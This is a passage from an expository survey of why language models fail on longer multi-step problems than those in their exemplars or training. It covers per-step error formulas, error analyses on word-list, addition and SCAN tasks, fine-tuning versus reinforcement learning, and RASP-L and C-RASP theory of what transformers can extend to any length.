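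Their remedy is to rewrite each exemplar as a row of numbered steps that shows its place in the sequence, with question marks for any step it doesn't cover. An exemplar of opposites becomes "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and an exemplar of swapping has the question marks at the first step. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks with 30 exemplars of each skill and two of the combination.

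| Model | No written steps | Chain of thought | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

Labelled steps did best on 10 of the 12 models. Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose there are *H* possible skills, a task combines *T* of them in order, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If a learner treats the combination as a single unknown rule, the number of exemplars it needs is proportional to

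*T* ln *H* + ln(1/δ)

whereas if it knows which step each exemplar belongs to, the number is proportional to

ln *H* + ln(*T*/δ)

With 100 skills, five steps and δ of 5 per cent, the first expression is about 26 and the second about 9. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the first grows in proportion to *T* and the second only with the logarithm of *T*. The proof shows that some learning method can achieve this, but only the experiments provide evidence that language models come close.

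Labels may also explain why the single-skill exemplars helped in the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues name the skill at each step, and removing the names hurt performance more than removing the skill descriptions. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' exemplar for adding three numbers contains two ordinary additions in the same detailed format as their exemplars of ordinary addition, which shows where that skill fits in. The proportions of exemplars also differed. Both studies used only a handful of exemplars, while Liu and colleagues saw the most harm with up to 60 single-skill exemplars and only a few of the combination. Labels may help stronger models less. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought, and Liu and colleagues did not test the leading models of 2025.

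## Where in a long solution does the reasoning go wrong?

Most of the accuracy curves so far fall as problems grow, even when the prompt spells out the procedure. One possible reason is that a model occasionally makes mistakes, and a longer solution gives it more chances to make one. Another is that each step gets harder as the problem grows. The two explanations predict different curves, and a short calculation can distinguish them.

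### A small chance of error at every step

Suppose a solution has *n* steps and each one succeeds with probability *q*, whatever happens at the others. The chance that the first two steps are both right is *q* × *q*, and the chance that the first three are right is *q* × *q* × *q*. Continuing to the end gives

accuracy = *q*ⁿ

The per-step error rate is 1 − *q*. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps succeed or fail independently, that the model never repairs a mistake, and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong.

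Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete. If *s* is the lowest acceptable chance of a flawless solution, the answer is about ln *s* ÷ ln *q*. With *s* at one half, a model can complete about 7 steps if it gets 90 per cent of its steps right, 69 if it gets 99 per cent right, and 693 if it gets 99.9 per cent right. This is the reasoning behind *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which cuts a task into the smallest possible pieces to lower the error rate of each.

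Dziri and colleagues proved a more careful version for chains, which allows for lucky recoveries. Let *s*ₙ be the chance that the state is right after *n* steps, ε the per-step error rate, and *c* the highest chance that a step turns a wrong state into the right one. The state after step *n* can be right because it was right before and the step succeeded, which has probability (1 − ε) · *s*ₙ₋₁. It can also be right because it was wrong before and the step happened to repair it, which has probability at most *c* · (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁). Adding the two gives

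*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) · *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

As *n* grows, this limit on accuracy falls exponentially towards *c* ÷ (*c* + ε). If recovery is impossible, *c* is 0 and the limit reduces to the simple formula. In the coin-flip task, a wrong state becomes right exactly when the model makes another mistake, so *c* equals ε and accuracy falls towards one half, the accuracy of random guessing. The curves that Laber and colleagues fitted to reasoning models in 2026 also fall exponentially towards a floor.

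Their other result covers solutions with parallel branches, such as a long multiplication, which needs a separate product for each digit of one number. They prove that accuracy also falls exponentially with the number of branches if errors are independent, the model combines the branches perfectly, and wrong branches rarely combine into a right answer.

The proofs apply to any solver with a fixed error rate, including a person working by hand, but they don't specify that rate. At one error in a million steps, a solution of 1,000 steps would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. The proofs also assume that recovery from errors happens only by chance. A model that rereads and corrects its work would have a much larger *c*. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of repairing a wrong state at each step, the probability of being in a correct state levels off at about 95 per cent,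 however long the solution.

The assumption that any mistake makes the final answer wrong also fails in some of Dziri and colleagues' own data. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size outside the training data, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised many products from pretraining and so could give a correct answer that its steps didn't support.

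### The word lists fall faster than the formula

The last-letter results of Zhou and colleagues can be used to test the formula directly. If each word is one step, the score at four words gives *q*, and the formula then predicts the score at every other length. The table compares those predictions with the results for the two-exemplar prompts. The last column for each prompt gives the error rate per word that would produce the observed score.

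| Words | Chain of thought, predicted | Observed | Error per word | Least-to-most, predicted | Observed | Error per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 84.2 | 4.2 | – | 94.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 70.9 | 50.2 | 8.3 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 39.8 | 8.8 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 59.7 | 31.8 | 9.1 | 83.1 | 74.0 | 2.5 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model got about half as many twelve-word lists right as it would have at a constant error rate per word. The implied error rate per word more than doubled between four-word and twelve-word lists. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy on twelve-word lists was 9 percentage points below the constant-rate prediction. Steps therefore seem to become less reliable as the list grows, but a few other things could produce the same pattern.

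Differences in difficulty between lists make accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts, so they cannot explain a faster fall. Suppose the model always solved half of the lists and solved the other half 68.4 per cent of the time at four words. Its average at four words would still be 84.2 per cent, but it would get 66 per cent of twelve-word lists right instead of the 60 per cent the formula predicts, because it would still solve all the easy ones.

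The prediction depends on how steps are counted. In least-to-most prompting, a list of *n* words needs only *n* − 1 joins. If errors occur in the joins, the prediction for twelve words drops from 83 to 80 per cent, and with 500 lists at each length, chance could account for the remaining gap between the prediction and the score. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four-exemplar version of the prompt, where the same calculation gives 86 per cent and the model scored 76.6. For chain of thought, counting joins lowers the prediction only to 53 per cent, far above the 31.8 observed.

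### Longer text and earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured the reliability of each step directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were nearly perfect in the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant 99 per cent success rate per turn, it would take 69 turns to fall that low.

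To find out why, they edited the conversation history. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone made steps less reliable. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more with each increase in the number of errors. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning models did not show it.

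The effect of length can explain the word-list results, but self-conditioning can't, because under exact match the first mistake normally makes the whole answer wrong, whatever follows. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model" that nobody has confirmed. Its evidence suggests instead that long runs either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

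### Is the model getting single steps wrong?

A formula for how often steps fail doesn't identify the type of failure. The model may perform an operation wrongly, skip part of the procedure or stop too soon, lose a result it has already worked out, or take the wrong item from the text.

Wrong operations are the easiest to test for. Every number in the nested sums of Stechly and colleagues has a single digit, including the intermediate results, so only 118 operations are possible. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3 on all 118 at several temperatures, and every model got every operation right. Yet GPT-4-Turbo averaged 50.4 per cent on expressions with 1 to 29 operations, with worked examples in its prompt.

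Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model has failed to learn the procedure, and that accumulating error is not the problem. The test of isolated operations shows only that faulty arithmetic is not the cause. A constant error rate would have to be about 5 per cent per operation to produce an average of 50.4 per cent over those lengths, and a model that unreliable would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of getting all 118 isolated operations right. But at each step in a long expression, the model must also find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression without changing it. Errors in finding and copying would accumulate in the same way, and the test doesn't measure them.

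Error counts from the prompting experiments also show few wrong operations. In the addition test of Hattie Zhou and colleagues, the model made no errors in the column sums. Denny Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed last-letter lists and found only six in which the model gave the wrong last letter for a word.

SCAN is the exception. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 split all the commands in the length test correctly, and its 13 errors came from misapplying two rules. In six cases it mishandled "twice" or "thrice" after "around". For example, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions, but for "run around right thrice" it wrote nine instead of twelve. In the other seven it treated "after" as "and". For "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice", it translated both halves correctly but kept them in the order they appear in the command, although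 "after" means that the second half comes first. Only one of the 14 exemplars that translate commands contained "after".

These errors cluster at a couple of difficult steps. *LEAD* (2026) also reports that newer models make most of their errors on a few hard steps in long puzzles and algorithmic tasks. Accuracy on such tasks depends on how many hard steps a problem contains, which need not rise in proportion to its length.

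### Does the model skip steps or stop too soon?

A network that has only produced short outputs in training may learn to end its answer at a familiar length. Anil and colleagues tested whether this explained why models they had fine-tuned on parity with scratchpads failed on longer strings. In their padded version of the task, every example had the same number of tokens, and the bit needed for each step was always the same distance away. The models did better but still failed on longer strings, so neither early stopping nor unfamiliar distances fully explained the failures.

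Skipped steps are rare in the prompting experiments, at least with the stronger models. Zhou and colleagues report that code-davinci-002 always split lists into the right sublists, whatever their length. They also print five failed chains of thought, on lists of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 words. In each one, the model wrote down the last letter of every word correctly but joined the letters wrongly. The older code-davinci-001 did skip steps. In SCAN it sometimes went straight from "run left" to "run around left twice", skipping "run around left", and so wrote two repetitions instead of eight.

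A related fault is using the wrong procedure at one step. In least-to-most prompting, the model sometimes applied the recursive step to the first two words, which need the base case. For example, it treated the single word "upper" as a solved list with the answer "er". This mistake appeared in seven of 20 failures on four-word lists but only one of 20 on twelve-word lists, because it can happen only once per list. Adding two exemplars eliminated the mistake.

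### Does it lose results it has already worked out?

The joining errors that remained with least-to-most prompting are losses of this sort. Zhou and colleagues counted them in a random sample of 20 failures for each combination of prompt and length. Some failures contained more than one mistake.

| Mistake | 2 exemplars, 4 words | 2 exemplars, 12 words | 4 exemplars, 4 words | 4 exemplars, 12 words |
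|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a letter while joining | 8 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Added a letter while joining | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Joined letters in the wrong order | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong procedure for the first two words | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong last letter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Miscopied the finished answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula can account for the growing string by counting each letter written as a step. Solving a four-word list means writing strings of 2, 3 and 4 letters, or 9 letters in all, while a twelve-word list requires 77. If every letter carried the same risk of error, the 94.0 per cent accuracy at four words would fall to about 59 per cent at twelve. The observed 74.0 per cent lies between this and the 83 per cent predicted by counting words, so each join becomes riskier as the string grows, but by less than in proportion to its length.

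The addition errors in Hattie Zhou and colleagues' study show the same thing more clearly. The table shows how many of the 78 wrong answers contained a mistake in each operation.

| Operation | Wrong answers with this mistake |
|---|---|
| Copy the unused digits of the second number | 42 |
| Count the digits of the second number | 19 |
| Copy the answer so far | 17 |
| Write the second number as a list of digits | 16 |
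| Copy the unused digits of the first number | 9 |
| Work out the new carry | 4 |
| Copy the old carry | 0 |
| Add two digits and the carry | 0 |

The model copied a single carry perfectly, but it often made mistakes with lists. It made far more of them with the second number than with the first, which the paper doesn't explain. The first mistakes in solutions were concentrated in the early steps, where the lists are longest. A constant error rate can't account for this, because it would spread first mistakes almost evenly over a solution.

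The cause may be the form in which the model stores its results. A state of fixed size, such as heads or tails, is no harder to hold after thirty steps than after three, whereas a string or a list of digits grows with the problem. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 128 billion parameters and put exemplars in its prompts, its error rate stayed roughly constant across the steps of coin-flip stories, as the simple formula assumes.

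### Does it pick the wrong item from the text?

Anil and colleagues saw a very different pattern in the models they fine-tuned without exemplars to solve parity with a scratchpad, in which the model writes the running parity after each bit. They measured the accuracy of the first few steps on strings of many lengths. On strings longer than those in training, even these early steps were inaccurate, although the model handled the same steps well in shorter strings. The extra bits at the end of the input therefore made the early steps less accurate. Errors building up from one step to the next cannot explain this on their own.

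They then looked for the part of the text that caused the errors. At any step, the model needs only the next bit of the input and the latest parity it has written. They trained one model on ordinary text, one with the irrelevant input bits hidden, one with the earlier scratchpad entries hidden, and one with both hidden. With both hidden, the model solved longer strings perfectly. Irrelevant input bits did more harm than old scratchpad entries. This is the strongest evidence that a model can have the right operation and the right state and still fail because it uses the wrong item. However, hiding the distractions also does part of the model's work, since choosing what to hide requires knowing which bit comes next.

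Later studies trace the difficulty to the attention mechanism. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, describe two faults. Attention can't fully ignore irrelevant items, and what the network has learned about distance may lead it to give weight to irrelevant items further away than any in training. When they changed the mechanism to discard irrelevant items and measure distance only among the relevant ones, models handled longer inputs much better. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) finds that as a sequence grows, the outputs of attention differ less from one input to another, much as the average of a hundred dice varies less than the average of five. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Either the faults in *TRA* or this loss of variation would lower accuracy from the first step onwards.

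Leading models in 2026 have trouble picking the right item when the text repeats itself. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 0s and 1s and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, which were well within the length they could process, and accuracy on longer ones often fell far below 50 per cent. The team then made strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and randomly changing some of the symbols. The more exact repetitions a string contained, the worse the models copied it.

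Their explanation is that a model copies by looking for an earlier place where the last few symbols were the same and writing whatever came next there, rather than by counting to the 500th symbol. In a string with many repetitions, several places match and the model can continue from the wrong one. The usual way of encoding positions encourages this shortcut, because the distance from a symbol in the copy back to its original depends on the length of the string. When Wen and colleagues instead gave each symbol a row and a column, so that each copied symbol was always in the same column as its original, small models trained only on copying perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times the training length.

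This may also explain some of the joining errors from 2022. Zhou and colleagues print ten failed last-letter solutions and ten successful ones, two of each at every length from 4 to 12 words. In four of the failures, the right answer contains the same pair of letters twice, and the model went wrong at or just after the second occurrence. For example, it wrote "teyssy" instead of "teysys" and "gsdcsyde" instead of "gsdcsdye". Only one of the ten successes contains a repeated pair. Other failures produce more familiar spellings, such as "ness" for "nesn". Twenty examples picked for illustration aren't enough to settle this, but they suggest that some lost results are selection errors on a smaller scale, in which the model loses track of its position in its own string.

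A similar confusion causes the name errors that Li and colleagues found in long coin-flip stories, where switching off one attention head often restored the right name. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites work in which models failed to line up the digits when adding numbers longer than those in training, which is also a failure to find the right item.

For comparison, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines models that do carry a procedure to greater lengths than they were trained on. The researchers trained small looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, to follow a chain of up to 12 relations through a network of linked facts, then tested them on longer chains. The position the transformer attended to moved along by exactly one token in each loop, and continued to do so past the positions in the training data.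 One of the two models also kept its current result in the same place throughout, where the next loop could read it.

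## Does training on small problems carry further than showing them in the prompt?

A prompt usually holds only a handful of exemplars, whereas training can use millions of solved problems. Training on a million sums teaches addition better than showing three in a prompt, at least for sums of the sizes in the training data. On larger problems, prompting did better in the first careful comparisons.

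### Fine-tuning on short strings and short programs

In 2022 Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to compute the parity of random bit strings. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits (an appendix gives 3 to 20), and the test strings had 3 to 40. Regardless of their number of parameters, all four models were almost perfect at the lengths seen in training and failed in the same way on longer strings.

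Their second task used short Python programs in which each line sets or changes a true-or-false variable, and the model must give the value of the variable on the last line. The models trained on programs of 3 to 8 lines and were tested on programs of up to 19. As a baseline, the researchers trained another model on the same programs with the lines in random order, so that it could not work out the answer by following the program. On programs of more than eight lines, the models trained on intact programs did no better than this baseline.

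Accuracy at the seen sizes did not predict accuracy at larger ones. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) or batch sizes, could make equally few errors at the seen sizes but differ greatly on larger ones. Training on scratchpads didn't solve the problem of generalising to larger sizes either, largely because the extra bits in longer strings distracted the models from the one they needed.

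Anil and colleagues traced the failure on parity to a shortcut. A person would go through the string tracking whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. A transformer layer reads all the bits at once, and attention can average them, which gives the share of ones and therefore the count. The network then only needs to learn which counts are even and which are odd. It can do this perfectly for every count in its training data, but what it has learned about 20 doesn't determine its answer for 21.

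The experiment with 30-bit strings supports this explanation. Outside the training range of 10 to 20 1s, the models averaged no better than guessing, but their accuracy alternated between zero and nearly 100 per cent with each additional 1. They tended to give one answer to strings of mostly 0s and the other to strings of mostly 1s, so they were right for every other number of 1s. If a model tracked the parity bit by bit and sometimes made mistakes, its accuracy would drift towards 50 per cent and never reach zero.

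The same researchers then tested a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model on the coin-flip version of the task, without fine-tuning. The prompt had a few exemplars with three or four people, and the model wrote out solutions for stories of up to 20 people at what the researchers call "highly nontrivial accuracy levels". These stories are about five times as long as the exemplars, whereas the fine-tuned models failed before reaching twice their training length.

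The two tests differ in more than the teaching method. The coin stories are in English, which the model knew well from pretraining, and they number every step, so "(4) Then Williams flips" in the question matches "(4) After Williams flips, coin turns to tails" in the solution. The model can use the number to find the line to read next, whereas the fine-tuned models went wrong when they had to find the next bit in a long row of unlabelled bits.

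Fine-tuning and exemplars can work together. On coin flips, fine-tuning the model with exemplars in every training prompt raised its accuracy at both seen and larger sizes. Fine-tuning it without exemplars helped on shorter stories but left it worse on the longest ones than the model without fine-tuning. On the programs, adding exemplars to fine-tuning made little difference. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model could already follow the coin-flip procedure, so training made its steps more reliable, but on the programs it had to learn something new and learned a shortcut. To check this, they fine-tuned the model on parity with a symbolic style of prompt that it had handled badly before training, and it again failed at larger sizes. This is only one check, but several later results fit the same explanation.

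### Every product up to a certain size

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested whether training on nearly every small problem would help a model solve larger ones. GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without exemplars, so they fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication directly. They used about 1.8 million question-answer pairs, covering nearly every product up to three digits by three or four digits by two, and kept 10 per cent for testing. GPT-3 was close to perfect on new products of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Fine-tuning on scratchpads gave the same result, as did similar experiments with logic puzzles and with the task of picking numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours.

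The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 needed more training, since small networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. They kept training for 60 passes through the multiplication data, at a cost of $50,000, and for 40 passes through the scratchpad version, at $40,000. Accuracy on larger multiplication problems did not improve.

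Many of the wrong answers were partly right, and Dziri and colleagues used a measure from information theory to predict which parts. If *Y* is a digit of the answer and *X* is some part of the question, then

relative information gain = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) ÷ *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the digit and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. The result is 1 if *X* settles the digit and 0 if it gives no help. The last digits of two numbers settle the last digit of their product, since a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. The first digits of the two numbers also say a lot about the first digit of the product. GPT-3 learned both patterns. It could therefore get the ends of a long product right without doing the multiplication, but the middle digits depend on many partial products at once.

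To find out where the fully correct answers came from, Dziri and colleagues compared the model's written steps with its training data. For each result in a solution, they counted how often the whole calculation leading to it appeared in the training solutions. In 7 × 49, for example, the 34 in the tens column is 7 × 4 plus the 6 carried from 7 × 9, and the same calculation appears inside 7 × 149. Such calculations were much more common in the training data when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. They concluded that transformers solve these problems largely by matching pieces of calculation from their training data and stringing them together.

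This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pieces came from the model's own steps. A step with a wrong result, and every step that depends on it, can't match a correct training solution, so wrong answers would tend to score lower on this measure even if the model knew the rule and only made a mistake in applying it. GPT-3's failure on larger products, even with scratchpads and so much extra training, is better evidence that it had not learned a procedure that works at any length.

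### Practising for a reward

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers or solutions it is given. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model when a solution it writes itself reaches the right answer. It works better on larger problems, though accuracy still falls as problems grow.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which the player must combine some numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained three open Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on puzzles with up to six. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

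| Numbers in the puzzle | In training? | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | yes | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 | no | 68 | 68 | 75 |
| 6 | no | 41 | 45 | 45 |

One success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard. If all the six-number puzzles were equally hard, a model that solved each of them in only 1.6 per cent of attempts would still score 41 per cent. But anyone can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, so a user could pick out the correct attempt.

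Park and colleagues also tested new arrangements of the same length separately from longer problems. They removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, it could write them but rarely did for the puzzles that needed them.

The structure of an expression affected its difficulty more than how many numbers it used. When the main operation was a subtraction, the smallest model answered correctly 92 per cent of the time if each side combined two numbers, but 73 per cent if a single number came first and the other three followed. For division the figures were 88 and 61 per cent. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model must commit to dividing A before it has worked out the divisor. The gap was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model. A comparison model trained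 by supervised fine-tuning did not show this weakness, so Park and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning rather than to the game.

### Practising single steps or whole problems

Training on single steps is easier to set and mark, but He and colleagues found in September 2026 that it prepares a model poorly for whole problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks such as inserting and deleting items in lists, search trees and heaps. One version practised single operations, and the other practised sequences of operations and was rewarded only if the final state was right. Both were trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested on sizes up to 30.

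Training on single operations usually improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on both, and the results on single operations were as good, or nearly as good, as after training on single operations alone. The difference was largest on a task that merges branches, in which the model builds a tree of running totals over a list. Every version of the model performed the separate steps almost perfectly. But as the lists grew, accuracy on the full task soon fell to nearly zero for the version trained only on those steps, and it fell a lot even for the version trained on the full task. Two other open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. So did a small test on requests to call software functions, where training on one call at a time did not prepare the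 model for several.

He and colleagues explain part of this with an inequality. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation problems, *T* the number of steps in a sequence, and *C* a measure of how well practice covers the situations that come up in sequences. Then

chance of failing the sequence ≤ *C* × ε, where *C* ≥ *T*

*C* is the largest ratio, over all situations, between the expected number of times a situation arises in a sequence and its share of the training examples. If training matches the sequences, *C* equals the sequence length *T*, so an error rate of 1 per cent guarantees only that a 30-step sequence fails at most 30 per cent of the time. If some situation, such as deleting from a heap that has just lost several items, is ten times rarer in training than in the sequences, *C* can reach 300 and the guarantee is worthless. Problems with branches are worse still, because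 several steps may be ready at once and the model must choose one, which it never has to do in single-step training.

Errors do not multiply in the other direction, from full sequences to single steps. If a wrong first step always ruins the sequence, a model that fails 10 per cent of its sequences gets at most 10 per cent of the first steps wrong. Because the inequality describes a worst case, it explains why practice on single steps may not be enough but does not prove that it must fail. The experiments provide evidence that it falls short in practice, and they agree with the prompting studies in which examples of two single skills often failed to get a model to combine them.

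### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

He and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on mixed sequences. For supervised training, they wrote templates that describe each insertion or deletion in words and give the updated list, and a program filled in the values. The supervised model did well at the sizes it was trained on but much worse on larger ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better, and they conclude that supervised training mainly taught the pattern of the training problems.

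However, the comparison changes several things at once. The supervised model trained for 300 steps and had to adopt a fixed style of solution. The other model trained for 30 steps, could keep its own style, and had a prompt that encouraged it to cross-check results. The advantage might come from building on a procedure the model already had, which is also how Anil and colleagues explained the coin-flip results.

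An experiment that controls all of the model's training data supports that reading. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges of operation counts, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right steps and the right answer.

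Training never increased the share of problems with 2 to 10 operations that the models could solve in 128 attempts, though it made them more likely to succeed on the first. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations brought reliable gains on problems with more than 10 operations, including those with 15 to 20. The gains reached 42 percentage points with well-chosen training problems. They vanished when the training problems were already familiar, which left the model little to learn, or so hard that it never found a right answer and got no reward to learn from.

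This complicates the idea of training on small problems to solve large ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves on a later one, and moving to harder problems as it improves. Their models were tiny and trained only on these word problems, so the exact ranges won't transfer to a commercial model.

### What a transformer can extend to any length

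Transformers can learn some general procedures from short examples without help. On some tasks, small transformers trained from scratch handle inputs much longer than those in their training data, and researchers can now predict fairly well which tasks these are.

The prediction depends on how the network handles position. A transformer reads all its input tokens at once, so it needs added information about their order, called a position encoding. In the simplest scheme, the network learns a separate set of numbers for each place in the text. It could learn that the 30th symbol of a copy comes from the 30th place in the original, but this would not help it copy the 60th. A procedure that refers only to the previous token, or to a token with a certain content, doesn't rely on numbered places and works at any length.

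In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) turned this into a conjecture. They started from RASP, an existing small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP program corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer, and loops are impossible because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can check whether one position comes before another or move to the next or previous one, but it can't, for example, find the middle of the input by halving its length.

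Zhou and colleagues used seven tasks to test the conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short examples is likely to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training examples must also be varied enough that no shorter, wrong program fits them.

| Task | Example | Short RASP-L program | Beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
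| Count from one number to another | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | yes | near perfect at twice the length |
| Find the most common symbol | a b b c b a c b → b | yes | perfect with ten extra symbols |
| Sort numbers | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | yes | strong at length 50 after training to 35 |
| Copy symbols that never repeat | a c d b → a c d b | yes | perfect at length 50 after training to 40 |
| Copy symbols that repeat | a a b a b → a a b a b | none found | fails |
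| Add two numbers | ordinary format | none found | fails within five extra digits |
| Parity | no written steps | none found | fails within five extra bits |

The two copying tasks show the difference most clearly. The leading models of 2026 seem to copy by finding an earlier match for the last few symbols, and this shortcut works at any length when no symbol repeats. When symbols repeat, as in "a a b a b", the network must instead track how many symbols it has already written, and no short RASP-L program does this.

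Changing the format of a task can change whether training on small problems carries over to larger ones. For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits with letters and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4+a3b7>b1a9". This lets the network find the digits it needs by their labels and work out each carry just before using it. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even when a carry had to pass through every column. With the answer in the usual order, labels were not enough for such sums until the training data included many long chains of carries.

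Models improved on parity in the same way. Given the string 00110 as "a0b0c1d1e0", the network writes "+c-d+", listing the label of each 1 and flipping the sign after it. Most models trained on strings of more than 35 bits then solved strings of 50. The scratchpads of Anil and colleagues had no labels, and their models lost track of their position in the string. But labels only help if the written steps are simple for a transformer. A scratchpad that looked natural to people made it harder for models to find the most common symbol.

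### From a conjecture to a proof

The conjecture had no proof, and nobody could show that a task has no short RASP-L program, only that none had been found. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed both gaps in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider an idealised learner that sees every input up to half a given length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them all. They prove that once the training inputs are long enough, this learner will also be right on inputs twice as long, provided that a single procedure solves the task at every length and uses position only in simple ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or at every second token. Choosing the simplest transformer leaves the learner only finitely many procedures to consider. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it when the training data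 reach that length.

They describe these procedures in a language called C-RASP, which can count tokens and compare the counts. To show that C-RASP cannot copy arbitrary strings, they split a text into two halves of *N* symbols and imagine giving the first to Alice and the second to Bob. For any network of the permitted kind, a message of about *C* × log *N* bits from Alice lets Bob calculate what the network does on his half, where *C* depends on the network but not on *N*. But to check whether his half is a copy of hers, Bob needs her whole half, which is *N* bits if the symbols are 0s and 1s. The message has about 10*C* bits for *N* = 1,000 and about 20*C* for a million, so it is too short for long enough strings. The same argument rules out adding *n*-digit numbers in the ordinary format.

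Huang and colleagues then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. They found programs for 13 of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks from earlier research, and the networks generalised to the longer inputs on all 13. They proved that no program exists for the other four, and the networks failed on those. One of the four looks trivial, since the network only has to say whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) links the same theory to persistent errors on FlipFlop, a similar test of remembering the most recent value.

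Written steps enlarge the range of tasks a network can handle, but only up to a point. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a solution for parity that needs no labels. For 1101 the network writes "E O E O", alternating between even and odd until it has written one more letter than there are 1s, so it only has to compare two counts. The last letter is the answer. But they prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the guarantee covers only problems that can be solved in a number of rounds of parallel counting that stays the same however long the input is. Computer scientists believe that working out whether a long nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true is not one of these problems.

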